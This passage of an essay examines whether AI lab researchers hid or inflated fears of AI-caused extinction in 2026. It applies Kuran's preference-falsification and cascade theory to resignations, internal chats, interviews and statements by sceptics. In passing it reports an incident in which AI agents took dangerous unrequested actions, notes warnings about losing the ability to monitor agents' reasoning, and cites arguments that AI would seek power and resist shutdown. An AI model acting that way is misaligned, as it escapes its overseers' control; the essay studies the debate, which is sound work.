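Coxon claimed directly that private and public views differed. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. His account covers the first two of the three disputed claims, since people who want to sound sensible are concerned about their reputations. But he named nobody, and he had known his colleagues at Anthropic for only four months.

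Messages from an internal Anthropic chat support Coxon. After the thread appeared, one employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and added that it was now "just public-facing". Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public and that this was a good thing. The New York Times saw the messages, so we don't have to rely on anyone's memory. But they come only from people who chose to comment, and employees who disagreed with Coxon may have preferred not to say so that night, when he was suddenly getting so much public attention.

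People's messages in a company chat may not reflect their private views either, because the messages carry their names and colleagues can read them. If worry is the respectable opinion at Anthropic, an unworried engineer might agree with worried colleagues for the same reason that a worried one might reassure a journalist. The messages show that staff spoke differently inside and outside the company, but not which version was closer to what they would have said anonymously.

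Earlier evidence comes from March 2024, when TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report that the US State Department had commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, whose staff had talked to more than 200 experts. Employees of some leading labs had privately told Gladstone's staff about lax safety practices and weak containment. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of these people expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly.

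This dates the private worry to at least two and a half years before Coxon resigned, so these employees can't have made it up afterwards. But it makes their motive for staying quiet less clear. Someone who stays quiet to keep her influence is being tactical, like the people Leahy and Alfour complained about, unless she is mainly protecting her own career.

Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, while many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" them. If he was right, much of the earlier silence about extinction at OpenAI was sincere rather than a way of hiding fear.

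The executives' public statements also complicate the story, because neither man had concealed that he thought AI was dangerous. Sam Altman had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Amodei had told a journalist there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". If they shared Coxon's fear, they had expressed it in milder words, which Kuran and Sunstein count as a mild form of falsification. But Amodei may have meant exactly what he said, since "really, really badly" would also cover a permanent dictatorship.

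### The case for a reputational cascade

Connor Leahy, then the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had long avoided speaking too publicly because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". He said there was now "a bit of a dam break". Zvi Mowshowitz later called Coxon's resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade" in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, using a popular name for a reputational cascade that brings hidden views into the open. Both men had been urging people to speak for years and were likely to welcome that explanation.

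The order of the posts gives some support to the idea that Hubinger, Wang, Turner and Wolfe had been waiting for somebody to go first. The first three attached their comments to Coxon's posts, and Wolfe attached his to Hubinger's, so someone else's post prompted each of them to speak. If the break-in at Hugging Face had been enough by itself, they could have spoken when OpenAI disclosed it seven weeks earlier.

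But the internal messages suggest that people at Anthropic had little reason to fear their colleagues' disapproval. People who have "all been saying" something are not in pluralistic ignorance. Hubinger didn't need Coxon to tell him what his colleagues thought. And since his job is to prevent AI from escaping human control, admitting that AI might escape was hardly a professional embarrassment.

The change in opinion may have happened outside the labs. In Kuran's inequality, S is the share of people who take the worried position, and the earlier examples counted only colleagues. Suppose a researcher cares equally about colleagues and outsiders. Half her colleagues voice the worry but only a tenth of outsiders do, so S is 30%. With the same invented numbers as before, she speaks publicly only if her private view is above 0.7. If the share among outsiders rises to 30%, S rises to 40% and her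 view only has to be above 0.6. Some researchers will now speak who wouldn't have before, although nobody at the company has learned anything new about their colleagues.

This version fits Leahy's remark, since a person who talks about extinction all day at work may still fear sounding like a lunatic to a journalist, a senator or her parents. It also fits the employee's comment that the message was "just public-facing now". But it makes the episode a different kind of cascade from the one people usually have in mind, in which frightened researchers discover that their colleagues are frightened too.

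Speaking was risky even for safety researchers. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications blunder or cynical marketing, a few weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. He couldn't have known how his employer would react, though that was much clearer four days later. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and on 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for companies to slow the pace at which they improve AI models. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

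After that, an Anthropic employee who voiced concern was agreeing with her chief executive, much as many signatories of the May 2023 statement had agreed with theirs. Later speakers therefore risked less, but we also learn less from them. The essay is better evidence of reduced pressure than the posts that preceded it, because employees could see from it what their employer would tolerate. Anthropic tolerated worry about AI in general and support for a slower pace across the whole industry, but an employee who thought that Anthropic should stop on its own was still disagreeing with her boss.

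Amodei's essay doesn't show that he had been hiding a wish to slow down. The New York Times mentions that he had argued for regulation in 2025, and he could have become more worried since then. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, according to two people who attended the meeting. Two sources also said that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. An executive who privately wanted to slow down would therefore have had legal and commercial reasons to keep it to himself, regardless of what his friends thought of him.

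### New evidence and a new audience

The July incident is the main rival explanation for what researchers said. It was a vivid example of AI systems doing something dangerous that nobody had asked them to do, and Coxon named it as a reason for his growing concern. Roy Bahat, who runs an investment firm, told the New York Times that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being evenhanded were "now sounding terrified". They may have stopped hiding fears they already had, or they may have become afraid only since June.

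The seven-week delay is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems. METR published its detailed findings only in late August, about two weeks before Coxon resigned, and people may take time to decide that an event has changed their mind. Chivers also reported that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had believed in the danger for years, so he seems to have changed his view of how soon to expect it. But Hinton's 10% was at the bottom of the range he had given before.

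In Kuran's theory, a researcher becomes more willing to speak if she grows more worried or if she expects more people to join her. The Hugging Face attack may have made researchers more worried, and Coxon's thread may have led them to expect more people to join them. But we would need to know what these researchers thought in June to tell whether the attack made them more worried or only gave them a respectable reason to mention a worry they already had.

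By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, which paddo calculated was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Axios described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Newspapers had published those odds for years, but most people hadn't read them or hadn't taken them seriously.

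Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that many people had warned about AI risk for years, but the public wasn't receptive. In his account, the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI changed that, so an otherwise unremarkable resignation drew wide attention. His argument explains why people listened, and it doesn't require any AI researcher to have hidden or changed a view.

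Alarm spread among the public partly through an informational cascade. A reader who became worried because Hubinger studies the problem and is worried was trusting an expert, as people trust doctors. But many others must have seen only that everyone was suddenly talking about extinction, and concluded that the concern probably had some basis. Their worry depended on other people's worry, which may have depended on very few experts.

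Sceptics thought that somebody had arranged all this. In the partisan newsletter *Follow the Power*, amuseonx takes up an argument by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that Coxon must have briefed the Wall Street Journal in advance because it published its story on the resignation 18 minutes before his thread. The first three people to share the thread with a comment, all within 15 minutes, worked for organisations concerned with AI policy or forecasting. amuseonx traces money from one philanthropic fund to several such groups, but concedes that no document shows the funder directing anyone to post.

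Coxon may well have planned his announcement, and the first people to share it may have been what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs. That would help explain why the thread spread so fast, but it wouldn't show that Hubinger or Wang was exaggerating, because a publicist can spread an opinion without inventing it. Sacks makes a better point when he asks what Coxon actually revealed. When WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He supplied a forecast and a description of how his colleagues talked, but no secret document.

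A third explanation is that people spoke because they finally had an audience. According to the New York Times, Coxon's message wasn't new to those who work on AI, but many of them saw the worldwide conversation as a moment to call for caution. This is neither a reputational cascade nor an informational one, since it doesn't require anyone to fear disapproval less or to raise their estimate of the risk. In Kuran's terms, these people spoke for intrinsic utility, because they now had a chance of affecting the outcome. Wang's post about extinction reached two million people on 9 September, whereas two days earlier such a post by a little-known engineer would have reached only her few hundred followers.

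The same report says that staff at several companies talked out of public view, in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six sources said that some were urging top executives to pause development. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. These people had been expressing their fear for some time and wanted it to make a difference, so hiding it doesn't seem to have been their problem.

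### The Palisade interviews

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, also tried to bring private opinion into the open that autumn by publishing video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

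Palisade says in its notes that the sample is unrepresentative. It recruited people through its contacts, most of those who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 by the time Smartmania wrote about the series. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. Even if every speaker was candid, nobody could use the interviews to estimate how many employees are worried.

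These statements are also weak evidence of a cascade, because some of the speakers had been public about their concerns for years. Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. Kokotajlo says in his interview that superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it, a belief he had already expressed openly.

The interviews are more useful for what people say about their own position. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers who suspect a marketing stunt that they should be suspicious, since a lab pays her. Irving went further than most and told Reuters that Amodei's call for a slower pace was too little. He thought companies exaggerated how much the race was a coordination problem, because any of them could stop unilaterally. An employee may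 be much more comfortable saying that the whole industry should slow down than saying that her own company should stop first.

### October to December

In late September David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and criticised it in The Atlantic. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. He remarked that blowing the whistle on an AI company had become something of a cliché. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, but as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

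Robinson was one of the most prominent people to quit in protest after Coxon. Mowshowitz, who praised him, observed that Robinson isn't that worried about existential risk, so it would be wrong in at least his case to treat a resignation as an admission of a hidden fear of extinction. Coxon's example may have encouraged Robinson to speak, but he spoke about how OpenAI was run.

Within days, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR,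 but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared that the way the company had talked about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day. In their statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never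 fired anyone for doing so. They said that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what it was.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether this was retaliation. The dispute was about information that reached outsiders, and neither side claimed that the researchers lost their jobs for saying that AI might kill everyone. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell which conduct to avoid, so they may avoid more than the company meant to punish. Someone at OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it was safe to post about extinction but dangerous to answer an evaluator's questions too fully.

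People continued to speak out. In October Turner told an audience in India that the chance of extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation was roughly one in three, as NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports. This figure, which he called intuitive, is higher than the 25% he gave in August, but the two may not refer to the same outcome. New York Magazine ran a cover feature based on interviews with people who had quit the labs.

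By late November some of the most serious complaints were anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen sources, in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic expressed alarm about unreleased models. Several worried that executives were out of touch with the danger and would choose profit over safety. The sources may have withheld their names because unreleased models are confidential, because they were criticising their bosses, or because they had seen what happened to Korbak and his colleagues.

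By then, Anthropic had listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus. An employee who told a reporter that AI could kill everyone was repeating something her company's lawyers had approved, but she went beyond the prospectus if she added that her own executives were making it more likely.

Around the start of December, Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit in public, had a remarkable record of changing what the companies do. He thought this was partly because many people there want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies are afraid that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave. If he is right, researchers who are hard to replace can protect one another by objecting together. But the sources in the November investigation preferred not to be named.

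## Evidence of pressure to conform, in both directions

Some sceptics think AI researchers have been hiding a lack of concern about extinction. In their account, most researchers never took the risk seriously, but a few famous and well-funded people promoted it so loudly that the rest stopped arguing or signed statements about it. Kuran's theory allows for people hiding their views in either direction.

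### Two silent majorities

In June 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) also repeated computer scientist Chris Manning's claim that AI has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software and don't share the views of "the loud AI Safety crowd". Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote a Facebook post calling for the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the post drew more than 150 comments, many from well-known researchers.

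People worried about extinction had made the same claim about their own side. Dan Hendrycks thought many colleagues were keeping their fears private, and the Center for AI Safety introduced its May 2023 statement by noting that such fears can be difficult to voice. Suppose that five out of 100 researchers have publicly warned about extinction, three have publicly dismissed it and 92 have said nothing. Either side could claim that the 92 privately agree with it, but to support that claim it would have to survey them anonymously and then find out why they hadn't spoken publicly.

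Both sides can also count the same person as support. Manning's majority believes that the risks can be mitigated. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median in most of the anonymous surveys, might well agree, and worried people would still cite her 5% as a sign that the field privately takes the danger seriously. LeCun's definition was even looser. He included people who don't believe in extinction scenarios "or" believe that we have agency in making AI safe, provided they favour open-source AI. He was trying to rouse this majority against people like Bengio, but Bengio, who argued against him in the comments, agreed that we have agency and would have fit the definition if he had liked open-source AI better.

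LeCun has misjudged the views of colleagues he knows far better than these people who have stayed silent. He once said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton, both of whom he has known for decades, gave AI any significant probability of killing everyone. Hinton puts the chance at 10–20%.

### Why sceptics wrote no letter

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who did foundational work on machine translation, objected to the way the letters used famous names. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that machine learning grew out of the work of thousands of people, but that the press had gone back to telling stories about "hero scientists", and that the letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top deliberately. He has immense respect for both, and Bengio supervised him. But he thinks any forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on subjective choices about which outcomes are likely and how bad each would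 be, so a forecaster's eminence doesn't make the forecast right.

Cho's objection is mainly about informational cascades. If Hinton's name heads a list of 300, the signatories could all have judged the matter independently, or the other 299 could have trusted Hinton's judgement. Cho didn't claim that anyone had signed under pressure.

Cho has never signed such a petition, and he thought a sceptical one would be absurd because nobody could sensibly sign a promise that there is "absolutely no way" a rogue AI will turn everyone into paperclips. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told VentureBeat that he was tempted to draft a reply to the May 2023 statement but wouldn't, because continuing to work on things that matter was better for his mental health.

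Neither man describes a fear of disapproval. Signing a statement that calls for caution is easier than signing one that says there is nothing to worry about. Published lists of signatories can therefore make researchers in a field look more worried than they are, even if they all feel free to speak.

Cho, one of the field's best-known critics of doom, also keeps his estimate of the risk to himself. He said he does so because he is just one individual and his authority is "not well-calibrated". So nobody can compare his private estimate with his public statements. His reason is modesty about forecasting, which is not preference falsification, and some other researchers who stay silent may have the same reason.

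Jernite did allege that all the attention to extinction was "insidiously" putting pressure on researchers who study other, current risks. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, added that constant repetition was making it normal to believe that only threats to civilisation as a whole matter. Both said so under their own names the day after the statement appeared, so the pressure hadn't silenced them. But this doesn't show whether others gave in, as a doctoral student might by quietly dropping a thesis on biased hiring software because extinction seemed to be what people wanted to hear about.

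### Different rooms

Sara Hooker, then head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, said that public discussion in spring 2023 treated existential risk as the dominant view of AI, but that it was a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference in early May. The few researchers who talked about it there told her they felt marginalised because they were in the minority.

In the invented example used earlier, a researcher voices the worry once the share of people doing so exceeds 1 minus her private view. Suppose her view is 0.45, slightly on the unworried side, so her threshold is 55%. She will dismiss the worry at a conference where 5% of people voice it and join in at a dinner where 70% do. Anyone who met her only at the conference would think her less worried than she is, and anyone who met her only at the dinner would think her more worried. Her behaviour depends on the norm at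 each event, not on the average of the two.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of AI companies, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at the labs. An engineer surrounded by colleagues who believe this risks little by agreeing with them and might lose something by calling the idea nonsense. The joke reported by The Straits Times, that some lab staff had lost count of the open letters they had signed, is consistent with such pressure. Once signing is routine, people may think less about each letter, and colleagues may be more likely to notice a refusal.

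But people also joke about things they do sincerely but too often. The joke reached the newspaper through two sources, and the article quotes nobody who signed a letter without believing it. Someone who had done that would have good reason not to tell a reporter, so the lack of such testimony is only slight evidence that people weren't conforming.

Worried people may also choose such labs in the first place, though prestige seems to push partly the other way. In an interview summarised in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Sun says that status steers people towards making AI more capable and away from making it safe, though less so for technical safety research, partly because of Hinton. She also thinks people such as the investor Marc Andreessen have successfully tied AI safety to "woke" politics in Washington. An engineer who posts about extinction might therefore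 please her team but damage her chances of a government job.

**Google DeepMind.** Employees of this lab took quite different public positions in September 2026. Ten days after Andreas Kirsch's alarmed post, members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, including a Google DeepMind executive, rejected the doom talk of some people in the field at an event during the General Assembly, according to *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (环球网, 2026), a Chinese report based on Agence France-Presse. Someone who dislikes doom talk may still think the danger is real, but the two statements are hard to reconcile with a strict company line in either direction.

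In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, described fears of extinction as a distraction from "real risks with this technology" (Fortune, 2023). Cohere for AI was his company's research arm, so an engineer there who worried about extinction would have been disagreeing with both Gomez and Hooker.

At Facebook, now Meta, the chief executive's views were clear much earlier. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought along several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, for support. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like his would harm the world. Musk was an outsider, but Facebook's own staff could guess how Zuckerberg would take similar remarks from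 them.

A norm like this can change. By July 2026 LeCun had left Meta, and the company's chief scientist signed Pacing the Frontier, though few other employees did.

**Universities.** In *Facing ai extinction (2023)*, published in New Scientist that April, a researcher who had spent ten years in the field recalls knowing the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assuming that other researchers must have good reasons not to worry. The researcher later decided that the reasons were mostly cultural and historical, and mentions several cycles of hype that had come to nothing. This looks like an informational cascade towards calm. If each newcomer takes the others' silence as evidence that the problem has an answer, a whole department can be sincerely unworried even though nobody in it has checked.

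Researchers can raise money by stressing either the dangers of AI or its benefits. Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that the organisations warning about extinction raise money by convincing donors that the danger is real, while researchers like him raise it by convincing agencies and companies that better software will bring benefits. He didn't question the sincerity of the people issuing the warnings. In its interview with Cho, VentureBeat noted that the Center for AI Safety got over 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's main donors are prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and takes extinction risk seriously. Students might learn to emphasise different things depending on whether their supervisor relies on money from that foundation or from a chip company.

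Some academics worry instead about deference to the AI industry. Stanford Critical AI Group's *Stanford, are you awake?* describes a university "deeply entangled with the AI industry" and promises to resist the conformist thinking that this encourages. The group presents no data on how many people conform. Since 2023, industry leaders have both promoted and dismissed the fear of extinction, so deference to them could push researchers in either direction.

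### Sceptics who kept talking

According to TechSpot, LeCun, one of the field's best-known sceptics, called the threat "ridiculous" in 2023 and "complete B.S." a year later. If the alarm of 2023 had made scepticism risky to express throughout the field, he should have become quieter or milder.

LeCun was just as blunt after Coxon resigned. Eight days later he spoke at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, where the audience applauded him as he walked in. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence and said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are not a viable route to humanlike intelligence. Forlini interviewed him at the start of October for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin,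 2026) reports that in that interview he blamed the recent incidents of rogue AI agents on leaky test environments. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and opposed slowing development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

Yann LeCun's open disagreement shows that pressure to conform has not silenced everyone who disagrees, but he may be the hardest person in the field to silence. People mocked his ideas about neural networks for decades, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, in which he says, "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my style." He also has a commercial reason to call large language models a dead end, because the company he runs, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to them.

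LeCun doesn't seem to have lost his friends by disagreeing, either. In October 2023, while he and Ng were arguing with Hinton and Bengio online, both posted photographs of themselves with Hinton, Ng's from a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. VentureBeat reported that LeCun's caption said people can disagree about important things and still be good friends. A young researcher can't count on the same tolerance, and this example doesn't show how she would be treated if she called the letters her manager had signed foolish.

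LeCun also puts pressure on people who disagree with him. He has called Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic", and The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him comparing those who predict disaster to "apocalyptic cults". He has been so consistent that there is little reason to doubt he believes what he says, though people who enforce a view in public don't always hold it. An AMI Labs employee who worried about extinction risk would probably hesitate to sign a public statement about it.

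### Named and anonymous concern

If people sign letters merely to fit in, more people in a group should express concern by name than anonymously. No published data allow that comparison for a frontier lab. It would require a count of staff who signed a statement and an anonymous poll of all staff on the same wording. The large surveys group lab employees with everyone else in industry, and signatory lists leave out the views of people who didn't sign.

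Even a perfect comparison would show only the net effect. Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 employees privately agree with a statement. If 100 of them are afraid to sign it, and 100 of the other 500 sign to please their colleagues, the list will have 500 names and a poll of private views will find 500 supporters. The totals will match even though one in five employees has misrepresented their view.

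Pacing the Frontier offers a partial test. Staff who signed it anonymously could expect no public credit. A few may have signed to please a friend who was collecting signatures, but most presumably agreed with the text. Those who gave their names could have signed out of conviction, conformity or both.

There is little sign that conformity produced much concern across the wider field. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than 1,000 respondents anonymously put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, while about 350 people initially signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and some of those weren't researchers. The comparison is very rough, since nobody asked most researchers to sign and the statement didn't mention a probability. But if the pressure to sign had been strong across the field, the signers would probably have outnumbered those anonymous respondents.

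Some early signatories of the pause letter sounded more worried than they were, but that isn't evidence that they signed out of fear of their colleagues.

### Do executives exaggerate?

In October 2023 Ng accused big technology companies of "lying" about some risks of AI to shut down competition. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting "regulatory capture", getting the government to write rules that suit the companies it regulates. If a few firms could persuade officials that powerful models are too dangerous to release openly, rivals that give their models away, such as Meta, would suffer most.

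An executive who privately thinks extinction absurd but warns about it to gain a licence is falsifying his knowledge for profit, while one who sincerely overestimates the danger is only wrong. LeCun seems to think some of them are sincere. He said that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used, and that some of these leaders were genuinely worried but mistaken, with "an unwarranted superiority complex". In Paris in 2026, he still went no further than saying that such warnings were partly a way to wrap oneself in ethics.

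Sources also differ on the context of his best-known line on the subject. In May 2026 he advised people not to listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest" in exaggerating the power of what they sell. Fortune (2026) presents the interview as a reply to predictions of mass unemployment and applies his phrase "extremely destructive" to those predictions. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) applies it to fears of extinction. His argument is stronger for jobs, because saying that a product can replace an accountant helps to sell it, while saying that it might kill people would put most customers off.

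The executives' past statements fit a simple story of marketing poorly.

| Date | Statement | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence | Nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding |
| June 2015 | Altman says AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" but will produce great companies first | While he was co-founding OpenAI |
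| May 2023 | Altman and Amodei sign the extinction statement | Six months after ChatGPT's release |
| November 2023 | Altman says he doesn't think "we're all going to go extinct" | Just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him |
| September 2024 | Altman publishes an essay whose only specific downside is disruption to jobs | OpenAI was getting closer to profitability |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes 14,000 words on how well AI could turn out | Partly a reply to his reputation as a "doomer" |
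| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman agrees | Both companies were planning stock-market listings |

Obsolete, which collected most of the earlier statements, argues that the founders became more reassuring as they had more investors, lawyers and regulators to worry about. If this is right, commercial pressure led them to play down the risk, at least until 2024. But expressing alarm may have helped OpenAI in 2015, when it needed donors and talented staff who wanted AI to be safe. Altman may also simply have become more hopeful as he watched the models improve.

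The article also reported that, among the people running the largest technology companies in late 2024, only Musk had stated explicitly that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft wasn't worried about AGI arriving, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had perhaps gained more from AI than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. This is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction serves big technology companies in general. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because a company that sells access to a closed model might profit from rules that would hurt a company that sells chips or gives models away.

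AI companies have a mixed record on regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules. OpenAI's opposition makes little sense if its warnings were meant to bring about regulation, unless it only wanted rules it could shape. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for rules enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Such rules could restrain OpenAI, but they could burden smaller rivals more.

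None of these public statements shows what the executives privately believe. An employee of a leading lab told Obsolete that they had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The employee is anonymous and might be loyal to the founders. But an executive who only pretends to be worried for the sake of regulators and customers has little reason to keep pretending in private with a colleague.
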